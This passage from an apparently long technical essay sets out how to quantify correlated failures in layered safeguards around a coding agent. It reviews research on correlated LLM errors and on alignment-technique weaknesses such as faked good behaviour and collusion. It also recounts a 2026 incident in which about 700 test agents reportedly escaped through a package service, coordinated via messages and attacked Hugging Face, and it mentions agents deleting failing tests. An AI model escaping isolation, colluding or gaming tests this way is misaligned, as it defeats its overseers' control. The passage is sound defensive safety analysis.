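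However, the formula describes an average over all the programs the teams might have written. A particular pair may do better or worse than that average, so a company can't use the formula to predict how its own two safeguards will behave.

### How diversity can do better than independence

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. A demand can then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the chance of joint failure becomes

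P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to find the same demands hard. It is negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than independent layers would. Suppose the hard demands are different for each method:

| Type of demand | Share of demands | A fails | B fails | Both fail |
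|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for A only | 10% | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.0091 |
| Hard for B only | 10% | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| Easy for both | 80% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0019 |

Each layer still fails on 10% of demands, but both now fail on only 0.19%. This is about a fifth of the rate for independent layers and about 1/44 of the rate when the same demands are hard for both layers.

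Designers should therefore look for layers that differ specifically in their weaknesses. A lock on the live database stops a deletion even if the program looks innocent, while an engineer may well be fooled by the program's appearance. The lock can't stop a program that uses legitimate access to send customers the wrong bills, but an engineer might notice the error at once. Pairing the lock with the engineer is therefore more promising than pairing two language models that both judge how suspicious a program looks. This remains a prediction until somebody measures how difficult real examples are for each layer.

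### The limit set by a shared cause

If the company doesn't know how difficulty varies, it can still calculate a worst case. Let γ be the probability that some shared cause is present on a given demand, and assume that every layer fails when it is. When it is absent, let the layers fail independently, with probabilities ε₁, ε₂ and so on. The chance that they all fail then satisfies

P(all fail) ≤ γ × 1 + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂…εₙ ≤ γ + ε₁ε₂…εₙ

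Eslamimehr proves the middle expression for AI safeguards. The shorter expression on the right is slightly larger and easier to use. As the company improves its layers, the product shrinks towards zero, but the bound cannot fall below γ.

The coding agent's layers may fail on 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 of demands, so their product is 0.0001. If a shared cause is present on one demand in 100, the bound is

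0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101

With 10 demands a year, there could be about 0.1 harmful events a year. The company had decided to tolerate 0.001 a year. A cause that is present 1 per cent of the time could therefore raise the risk to a hundred times the tolerated level, even if every layer met its own requirement.

The bound also gives the company a requirement on the shared cause itself. To show in this way that all the layers fail together on no more than a fraction δ of demands, it must first show that γ ≤ δ. Any remaining allowance limits the product:

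ε₁ε₂…εₙ ≤ (δ − γ) / (1 − γ)

The company's δ is 0.0001, and its original budget gave all of it to the three layers, which leaves nothing for shared causes. If the company reduced γ to 0.00005, it would also have to halve the product, for instance by cutting the monitor's miss rate from 0.05 to 0.025. If γ is above 0.0001, no improvement to the individual layers can support the claim, and the company would have to remove the shared cause or add a layer that the cause doesn't affect.

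This is a worst case, and the true risk may be lower because a shared cause often weakens layers without disabling them. If the hard demands in the earlier example are treated as the shared cause, γ is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.1, reasonably close to the actual joint failure rate of 0.083. It was close because the layers almost always failed on hard demands. The bound would be much too high if hard demands only doubled each layer's failure rate.

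For just two layers, Eslamimehr gives an exact formula that uses the correlation ρ between their failures:

P(both fail) = ε₁ε₂ + ρ √(ε₁(1 − ε₁) ε₂(1 − ε₂))

If the monitor misses 5% of harmful programs and the engineers miss 10%, both would miss 0.5% of them if their misses were uncorrelated. A correlation of only 0.1, which many researchers would call weak, raises this to about 1.15%. When failures are rare, the chance that both layers fail is very sensitive to small correlations, so a company can't dismiss a correlation because it looks small.

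### Testing the layers on the same demands

The formulas show which quantities matter, but none of them supplies the values. To get those, the company has to give the same demands to every layer and record which ones each layer misses. Separate scores aren't enough. Suppose the company runs 1,000 planted harmful programs past the monitor and the engineers, and finds that the monitor misses 50 and the engineers miss 100. Either of these sets of results would produce those scores:

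| Outcome | Expected if the failures are independent | Possible if they share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the program | 5 | 40 |
| Only the monitor misses it | 45 | 10 |
| Only the engineers miss it | 95 | 60 |
| Both catch it | 855 | 890 |

With the shared weakness, the pair lets through eight times as many harmful programs as it would if the two layers failed independently. The engineers miss 10 per cent of all harmful programs but 80 per cent of those that get past the monitor, which are the only ones they would see in practice.

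To produce this table, the engineers have to review every program in the test, including those that the monitor would have blocked. They should also work under normal conditions, which include believing that the monitor has already approved each program. This belief may make them less careful. If it does, the monitor's presence raises their failure rate, and a test in which they don't hold the belief will miss this effect.

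The choice of programs matters as much as their number. The company should include several kinds of harmful change, including some that testers designed to get past each layer, and report the joint misses separately for each kind. An average over mostly easy programs could hide a group that gets past every layer. Eslamimehr similarly recommends estimating γ and the correlations between layers from simulated attacks and from exercises in which conditions drift from those the safeguards were built for.

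Some shared causes of failure won't show up in the test, however many programs the testers write. A shared login service, for example, may work throughout the test and fail a month later. The company can switch off each shared service in turn and check that the layers block changes by default. ONR similarly expects nuclear operators to analyse the loss of essential services, including the case where the backup also fails.

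Even a good joint test is much better at exposing strong dependence than at ruling out modest dependence. If the failures were independent, 11 or more joint misses in 1,000 programs would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so the 40 in the table would be overwhelming evidence of dependence. But a result of exactly 5 would not prove independence, since a true rate of up to about 12 in 1,000 could plausibly produce it.

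The company could plan on the higher figure, a joint miss rate of 0.012 for the monitor and the engineers. If it has good grounds to treat the permissions as independent of those two layers, it would expect 10 × 0.012 × 0.02 = 0.0024 losses a year. That is more than twice the tolerable rate of 0.001, so the company would need to strengthen a layer or run a larger test before it could claim to meet its target.

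## Whether AI safeguards fail together

Sceptics expect AI safeguards to do badly when tested together. A company may build its coding agent, monitor and AI reviewer on the same base model, and even models from rival suppliers are trained with similar methods on much of the same text. An attacker, or an agent able to plan around its overseers, would also search for an input that defeats every layer rather than send requests at random. If the sceptics are right, a fourth AI layer would add expense and reassurance but hardly any protection.

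*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains why related models might miss the same flaws. Companies increasingly use one family of models to write software, defend it and test it. What a model learned in training affects both the code it writes and the code it flags as wrong, so a related model checking that code is likely to miss the flaws the first one introduced. Anyone who plants misleading examples in public training data could also affect every model that learns from them.

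### Seven techniques and seven conditions that could defeat them

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended:

| Technique | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds of answer they prefer |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, guided by written rules |
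| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and ends up better than the supervisor |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner |
| Representation engineering | Developers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals |
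| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and a new model learns from the combined results |

They then judged which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. Their table comes to this:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The technique costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
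| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
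| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six of the seven weaknesses. Human feedback has five of those six. These three techniques are the cheapest and fit most easily into the way companies already train models, so a developer is likely to combine them. According to the table, the combination has almost the same weaknesses as human feedback alone.

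Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, while representation engineering should withstand four of debate's weaknesses, including sudden jumps in ability and collusion. Only the last condition in the table defeats both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on this pair, but they know of no highly capable general system trained with debate.

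Representation engineering and Scientist AI look like an even better combination in theory, because no condition clearly makes both fail. But cost differs from the other conditions, because adding a cheap technique doesn't make an expensive one affordable. If nobody pays to build Scientist AI, a developer is left with representation engineering and its two weaknesses.

Some entries in the table also conflict with the paper's text. Iterated amplification is marked as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to both. Scientist AI is marked as unclear on extreme abilities, which the text lists as a failure mode. The discussion section lists deception as the only vulnerability of representation engineering, while the table and the detailed analysis also include poor generalisation. These conflicts affect the recommendations, because Dung and Mai favour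 Scientist AI and iterated amplification for having the fewest failure modes. If the table matched the text, iterated amplification would have four, twice as many as representation engineering.

All the entries are judgements, which Dung and Mai describe as highly exploratory. Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely each condition is, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition might still fail on different occasions. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and controls on how people use a model. It supports the sceptics on training techniques, but provides little evidence about the coding agent's permissions or its human reviewers.

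### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers have been measuring joint failures for forty years because of a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This makes the system much more reliable if the teams make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and checked its answers against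 those of a thoroughly tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

One mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed every time the second did, so using it as a backup for the second would not have prevented any of those 37 failures.

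About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave behind the mistakes that many people make. If so, safeguards that have each passed thorough tests could still share many of their remaining weaknesses.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small problem. They concluded that the gain from using multiple versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that multiple versions never help. Some supporters of the technique criticised the study despite these caveats, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

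### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents worked from the original specification. Combinations of five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

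That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with a tenfold excess for the students. One poor program lowered this ratio by failing 10,469 tests, which raised the expected number of coincidences. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as independence would predict.

Switching to another agent product gave limited protection against shared failures. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different products in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

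Ron and colleagues then formed every trio from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. Failures fell from an average of 387 for a single program to an average of 131 for a trio, which they consider strong evidence that the technique is useful.

Their figures also show that much of the gain came from outvoting the worst program. That program alone accounts for more than half of all the failures, and in a trio the other two programs nearly always outvote it. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173 failures, much closer to the trios' 131. Voting was much less effective against the error that many programs shared. The 5,452 trios that failed any tests did so because at least two members had made the same mistake, and they failed about 416 tests on average and never more than 419.

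### Less than half of the expected gain

One specification might be unusual, so broader evidence is useful. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is

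E = F₁F₂ / T

If failures were independent, two programs that fail 3 and 4 of 10 tests would share 1.2 failures on average. On ordinary inputs, about 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. The figure rose to 72 per cent on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed, where a backup would be especially useful.

They also calculated how much of the potential benefit a majority vote achieved:

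effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

A vote among five programs raised R, the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 0.88 to 0.91. Independent failures would have raised it to roughly 0.95. The vote's effectiveness, meaning the share of that larger gain it achieved, was 0.44. When all five programs came from one model, the effectiveness was only 0.24. Varying the style of prompt made almost no difference.

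The choice of partner mattered more. One pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.69. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. The strongest pair scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. A company that can make only one improvement may gain more from a better monitor than from a second one.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic error. Similarly, a single weakness could cause two monitors to miss different examples in a test, making them look more independent than they are.

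### Models that judge other models

Monitors and AI reviewers judge work instead of producing it, so experiments on judging are closer to the question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth this many independent judges:

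n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges would hardly help, because if the average correlation stayed the same, the equivalent number of independent judges could not exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also finds this kind of ceiling when every pair of judges has the same positive correlation.

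The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about 9 per cent of the items, so a company should not treat a unanimous verdict from its AI reviewers as near-certain.

By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the questions. This suggests that people's errors are less alike, but the comparison favours people. The human majority defined the right answer, so any error that most annotators shared was not counted.

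*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

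*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. The researchers then asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A monitor built on the same base model as the coding agent may therefore be unusually lenient towards the agent.

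Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend among programs, where stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. They think strong models avoid simple mistakes that weaker ones share. The two results may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answer a model chose, and an accurate model's few remaining errors may be on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. All of these studies used models that newer ones have overtaken, so neither trend is a reliable basis for planning safeguards for the next generation.

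### Why these numbers don't transfer directly to safeguards

The experiments are good reason not to assume that models from different suppliers fail independently. They don't show how often a company's safeguards would fail together, partly because most of the experiments use majority votes. A vote among three programs fails if two are wrong, but a harmful change gets through a stack of safeguards only if every layer misses it.

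In Kohli's results, the majority of the nine judges was wrong on 28 per cent of the items, but all nine were wrong on only 5 per cent. If any single judge could have stopped a mistake, the panel would have been far better than its best member. That rule would also have been very inconvenient, because at least one judge was wrong on 71 per cent of the items. A company that lets any single AI reviewer block a change gets more protection out of the same correlated models, but may also reject many good changes.

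The 60 per cent figure from Kim and colleagues is the rate at which two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A monitor can only allow or block an action, so two monitors that are both wrong about a harmful action always give the same wrong answer, which is to allow it. To estimate joint failure, the company needs to know how often both monitors are wrong, which this figure does not measure.

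Safeguards could do worse than these experiments suggest, for two reasons. The test inputs weren't chosen to defeat all the programs at once, as an attacker's would be. If one random input in 10,000 gets past every safeguard, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The contest problems also had precise specifications and a single right answer, whereas "harmful" is open to interpretation.

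AI safeguards could, however, fail together much less often than the programs in these experiments, because they can do different jobs and use different information. All the programs in each experiment had the same job and worked from the same description of it.

### What layers still add

Layers of safeguards can be useful without being fully independent. Suppose the first layer misses 10 per cent of harmful changes and each further layer misses half of those that reach it. Three layers then miss 2.5 per cent, a quarter as many as the first layer alone, which is well worth having, especially if the extra layers need few resources. But the coding agent's budget allows a combined failure rate of only 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent, which would take 11 layers at these rates.

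A better reply is to choose safeguards that work in different ways. Ghanem expects AI checkers to share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, but does not expect this of conventional analysis tools or mathematical proofs, for the kinds of fault they cover. A permission check compares an account with a list, so a persuasive comment in the code has no effect on it. Physical limits differ even more, because no program can erase a backup disk that somebody has unplugged and locked away. Human institutions, such as a rule that two managers must approve a mass deletion, are slow and fallible, but an input designed to fool a language model won't necessarily fool the managers.

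Dung and Mai likewise consider monitoring and governance promising precisely because they differ so much from the training techniques in their table.

Even very different safeguards can fail for the same reason. If the specification contains an error, no check against that specification will detect it. The company might also have used its coding agent to write the permission software, in which case a flaw in the agent could affect both. Pressures that gradually weaken several safeguards at once also affect safeguards that are unlike each other.

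The sceptics therefore have a good case against a stack made entirely of language models, even though nearly all the evidence comes from programs and quizzes. Their case against a mixed stack is much weaker, but the case for one rests mostly on reasoning about how the safeguards work, and few measurements support it.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether related models fail together across building, defending and testing, and proposes a ratio for pairs of these roles:

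r = P(a flaw is written and missed) / (P(the agent writes a flaw) × P(the monitor misses a planted flaw))

A value of 1 indicates independence, and a higher value means that the monitor is worse at catching the agent's flaws than other people's. Suppose the coding agent writes a harmful flaw in 50 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses 15 of them, although it misses only 10 per cent of the flaws that testers plant (all invented figures). Then

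r = 0.015 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 3

The monitor is three times as likely to miss the agent's flaws as the planted ones. This might be because the two models are related, or because the agent's flaws are harder to spot. To find out, the company could test a monitor of similar quality, built on an unrelated model, on the same flaws. If that monitor also misses 30 per cent of the agent's flaws and 10 per cent of the planted ones, the relationship between the models probably doesn't explain the difference.

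Tests with planted flaws can't provide this ratio on their own. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of 63 flaws that had been created for the competition. This result doesn't show how well those systems would have found flaws written by a closely related model.

The company should also extend its joint test of the monitor and the engineers to other pairs of layers, such as two language models, or a model and a permission check. Sceptics should expect the two models to miss many of the same changes. Defenders of mixed stacks should expect much less overlap in pairs that combine different kinds of safeguard. If the overlap is similar, combining different kinds achieves much less than its supporters claim.

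Average results would not show how well the safeguards resist someone deliberately looking for a weakness. Authorised testers could try to get a harmful change past the whole stack, then past its best layer alone, and compare how long each takes. If the whole stack takes hardly any longer to get past, the extra layers add little against a determined attacker, even if they catch many ordinary mistakes. The company would need to repeat these tests whenever it replaced a model, and look for common causes of the misses as well as counting them.

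If no harmful change in a thousand got past all the safeguards, we could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that they fail together at most about once in 330 changes. Claiming a rate of at most one in a million would take about 3 million changes with no joint miss, and Butler and Finelli's objection to relying on experiments at extremely low failure rates applies here too.

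## Writing requirements when the failure modes are poorly known

Joint tests can measure how often the coding agent's safeguards miss harmful changes that testers plant, but they reveal much less about failures no tester has imagined. Engineers may also have other gaps in their knowledge, and a requirement that addresses one kind of gap may be useless for another.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Engineers may never have thought of a failure mode. They may know the mode but not what triggers it, or know both but not how often it happens. Each gap breaks a different part of the derivation:

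| What engineers don't know | Example for the coding agent | What breaks | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure mode | Two copies of the agent pass each other messages through a shared file store | The list of causes, the check that requirements cover every hazard, and the choice of tests | The objective and the safety functions |
| The trigger | The agent sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, and nobody knows which tasks prompt this | The conditions written into a requirement, and the boundary of the operating domain | A requirement that blocks the deletion itself |
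| The frequency | The agent tries to switch off the database lock, and nobody knows how many times a year | The division of a tolerable risk among the layers | The choice of layers |

The mildest problem is an unknown frequency, where the company knows which layers it needs but not how reliable they must be. The company tolerates 0.001 losses a year, so if the agent attacks the lock λ times a year, the layers together may fail on at most 0.001 / λ of demands. If λ could be anything from 1 to 1,000, that limit ranges from 0.001 down to 0.000001.

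An unknown trigger also undermines testing. If an agent misbehaves only on tasks it can't complete, a test made up of solvable tasks may never record a failure, however long it runs. A failure mode that nobody has imagined is worse, because it has no row in the table of failure modes and so leaves no blank for a reviewer to notice.

Carlucci and colleagues met all of these problems when they considered quantifying the risk of loss of control. They had no established way to break the path to such an event into steps, no catastrophic case had ever happened, and tests of how models tend to behave were too immature to provide inputs for the estimate.

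### Protecting a function whatever the cause

One response is to require that a safety function be maintained, without specifying what might threaten it. The nuclear industry moved towards this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but the operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Their procedures had relied on them to identify the accident. The industry then wrote procedures that operators can follow without a diagnosis. Operators check a short list of functions, such as whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether enough water is reaching the core, and restore any that are failing.

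For the coding agent, the requirement might be "The company shall detect any loss of isolation within 30 minutes and contain it within another 30". Testers can open a route out of the test systems without warning the staff, then time the response. The company can also plant a decoy password that no legitimate job uses. Any attempt to use it is a sign that isolation has failed, whatever the cause.

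A safeguard has to be sized for a specific worst case. An engineer can't size a relief valve without knowing the largest inflow it must handle, and the requirement "contain it" gives no equivalent figure. Nuclear designers derive the worst case from the physical limits of the plant. They size the emergency cooling for a complete break of the largest pipe in the coolant circuit, whatever the cause, because no other single pipe could leak faster.

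The company can do something similar for stolen data. If the outgoing connection carries r bits per second and staff cut it after a time T, the amount lost, D, satisfies

D ≤ rT

At 1 megabit per second and 60 minutes, D is at most 450 megabytes. Copying out a model whose files take up a terabyte would take about 93 days at that rate. Limits on outgoing data are among the safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues assumed their composite company might have. But a password is only a few dozen bytes long, so no practical speed limit would stop it from getting out. The function can be sized to guard against bulk theft, but the company has to protect small secrets by keeping them out of reach.

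### Planning for failures beyond the expected ones

Nuclear engineers also write requirements in tiers. The first tier is the design basis, which they analyse with cautious assumptions. The second is design extension conditions, which are worse or less likely accidents, often involving several failures at once. Engineers may analyse these with more realistic assumptions. For the worst outcomes, they aim for practical elimination, which means making the outcome physically impossible or showing with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. The IAEA applies the term to sequences of events that lead to an early or large release of radioactive material.

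The surest way to eliminate an outcome is to remove something it needs. Operators of many boiling-water reactors fill the containment with nitrogen so that hydrogen has no oxygen to burn with. The coding agent's requirements could follow the same tiers:

| Tier | What the company assumes | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis | The agent attempts a forbidden action and the safeguards are working | The permissions refuse the action and the monitor pauses the agent |
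| Design extension | The agent has taken control of any one safeguard | Control of that safeguard gives the agent no route to live systems |
| Practical elimination | The agent has taken control of everything on the network | One copy of customers' records stays on a disk with no network connection |

The middle requirement doesn't depend on knowing how the agent took control. To check it, the company gives testers the administrator's password for each safeguard in turn and sees what they can reach. Ten safeguards need ten such tests, plus 45 more if the company also tests for the failure of every possible pair.

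Practical elimination has a narrower use for AI than for reactors. Nobody can yet show with high confidence that a harmful action by an advanced model is extremely unlikely, so the only remaining way to practically eliminate the action is to make it physically impossible. Developers must also identify the conditions the harm needs and where those conditions could occur. At Fukushima, hydrogen escaped from the nitrogen-filled containments into buildings full of air, where it exploded. The means of harm are also often what make a system useful. A coding agent with no outside connections can't fetch the software packages it needs, although the company could copy approved packages in by hand.

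### Narrowing the domain and adding margin

If engineers don't know what triggers a failure, they can keep the system close to conditions in which it has worked. Aircraft designers assume limits on speed and load, pilots stay within them, and the structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service.

However, a margin in one quantity may give little protection in another. The makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, tested part of its cabin to twice the working pressure and believed a cabin this strong would not crack in ordinary use. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, because repeated pressurisation had fatigued the metal.

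For the coding agent, the company could write "The agent shall work only on the billing program, on tasks that would take an engineer no more than two hours", and allow this work only after the safeguards have held on eight-hour tasks. This gives a fourfold margin in task length, but it may give no margin against a short task that is impossible.

The company knows where its coding agent works, which partly answers the common objection that a general-purpose model has no natural operating domain. But the same model may also run in training and in safety tests, with different safeguards in each, so evidence from one setting may not apply to another. An agent can also change its surroundings, whereas SMIRK, the simulated braking system, could not add a second pedestrian to its road. An agent that finds a password has enlarged its own operating domain, and the company's statement about permitted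 uses won't prevent this. The company therefore also needs the isolation requirement, so that something outside the agent enforces the boundary.

### Tightening the rules after a warning

A conditional requirement takes effect when a stated event occurs. For example, if one of a nuclear plant's emergency generators breaks down, the operators have a fixed time, often 72 hours, to restore it or begin shutting down. Since 1979, the American nuclear regulator has also run a programme that examines precursors, which are events that could have become accidents if more had gone wrong. Analysts estimate how close each came to damaging the core.

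The coding agent's requirement might be "If an agent leaves its test system by an unapproved route, the company shall stop every agent that uses the same service until it has closed the route". This kind of requirement suits a failure mode that is known but whose frequency is not, because the company can start with a rough guess of the frequency and use the warnings to correct it.

How many warnings it gets depends on how easily each escape turns into an accident. If this happens with probability q, independently each time, the expected number of warnings before the first accident is

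(1 − q) / q

Suppose each escape has probability q of causing an accident, and each escape that doesn't cause one serves as a warning. If q = 0.01, the company gets an average of 99 warnings before the first accident. If q = 0.5, it gets an average of one, and half the time it gets none. A more capable agent probably has a higher q, so the company may get fewer warnings as each escape becomes more dangerous.

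People must also recognise a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water, much as operators at Three Mile Island would 18 months later. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer understood the danger, but their advice didn't reach Three Mile Island in time.

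### When nobody can measure capability

Many conditions in AI developers' frameworks refer to a model's abilities rather than to incidents, so a company needs to know what the model can do to check them. The same is true of the constraint derived from H-4, that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known measure. METR estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, runs the model on them, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

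P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to place the curve accurately. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." It had already explained the problem in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). As models solved more of the suite, the results depended more on choices in the analysis, and correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A correction of that size could move a model across a threshold.

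The notice concerned the tasks METR was using then. On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 16-hour limit therefore may not apply to METR's newer measurements, but longer tasks have evidently not solved the problem.

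A precise figure would still be a poor basis for sizing a safeguard, because a model's abilities are uneven and the safeguard has to withstand the strongest of them. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the success rate of the company's agents without human help at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. In METR's November tests, AI systems designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

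It also has to withstand rare successes. With h = 16 hours and k = 1 (invented values), the curve gives a 1 per cent chance of success on a task that would take an expert 1,584 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. If 10,000 agents attempted it, about 100 would succeed. The real number could be much lower, since the curve is unreliable so far from its data and repeated attempts may not help. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about two hours and always failed on another third.

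Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google. If he is right, a company that relies on the benchmark will build stronger safeguards than it needs, which is safer than building ones that are too weak. But average success on research tasks doesn't measure how often one agent in thousands might find a way out.

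Better access to evidence helps less than one might hope. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain.

A company can test the model directly against the safeguard instead of measuring both on a common scale. The requirement "The strongest available model, told to escape, shall fail in all 300 attempts" can be checked. Meeting it supports a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of escape per attempt is about 1 per cent or less. The result applies only to that model, and only if the model tries its best. The test environment also needs safeguards before anybody knows how capable the model is.

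### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI faced that problem in July 2026. It was testing how well several models could attack software and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, which would have hidden the models' true ability. According to its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a shared service that supplied software packages. They reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They also broke into some of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

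Three outside researchers investigated the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Several assumptions had failed:

| Assumption | What happened |
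|---|---|
| The agents could not communicate | They noticed one another's activity in the package service and left messages there |
| Without direct internet access, the agents would stay offline | The package service gave them an indirect route |
| The tasks had solutions | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the messages |
| Staff would recognise a serious warning | On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the agents and advised that the test could continue |

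All three kinds of ignorance were present. Researchers had known for years that models sometimes cheat to get a high score. But they had not identified the combination of impossible tasks, long effort and messages from other agents as a trigger, and they had no good estimate of how often it would arise. Hundreds of agents organising an attack seems to have been a new failure mode, and OpenAI calls it the first known case.

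### Which requirements would have covered it

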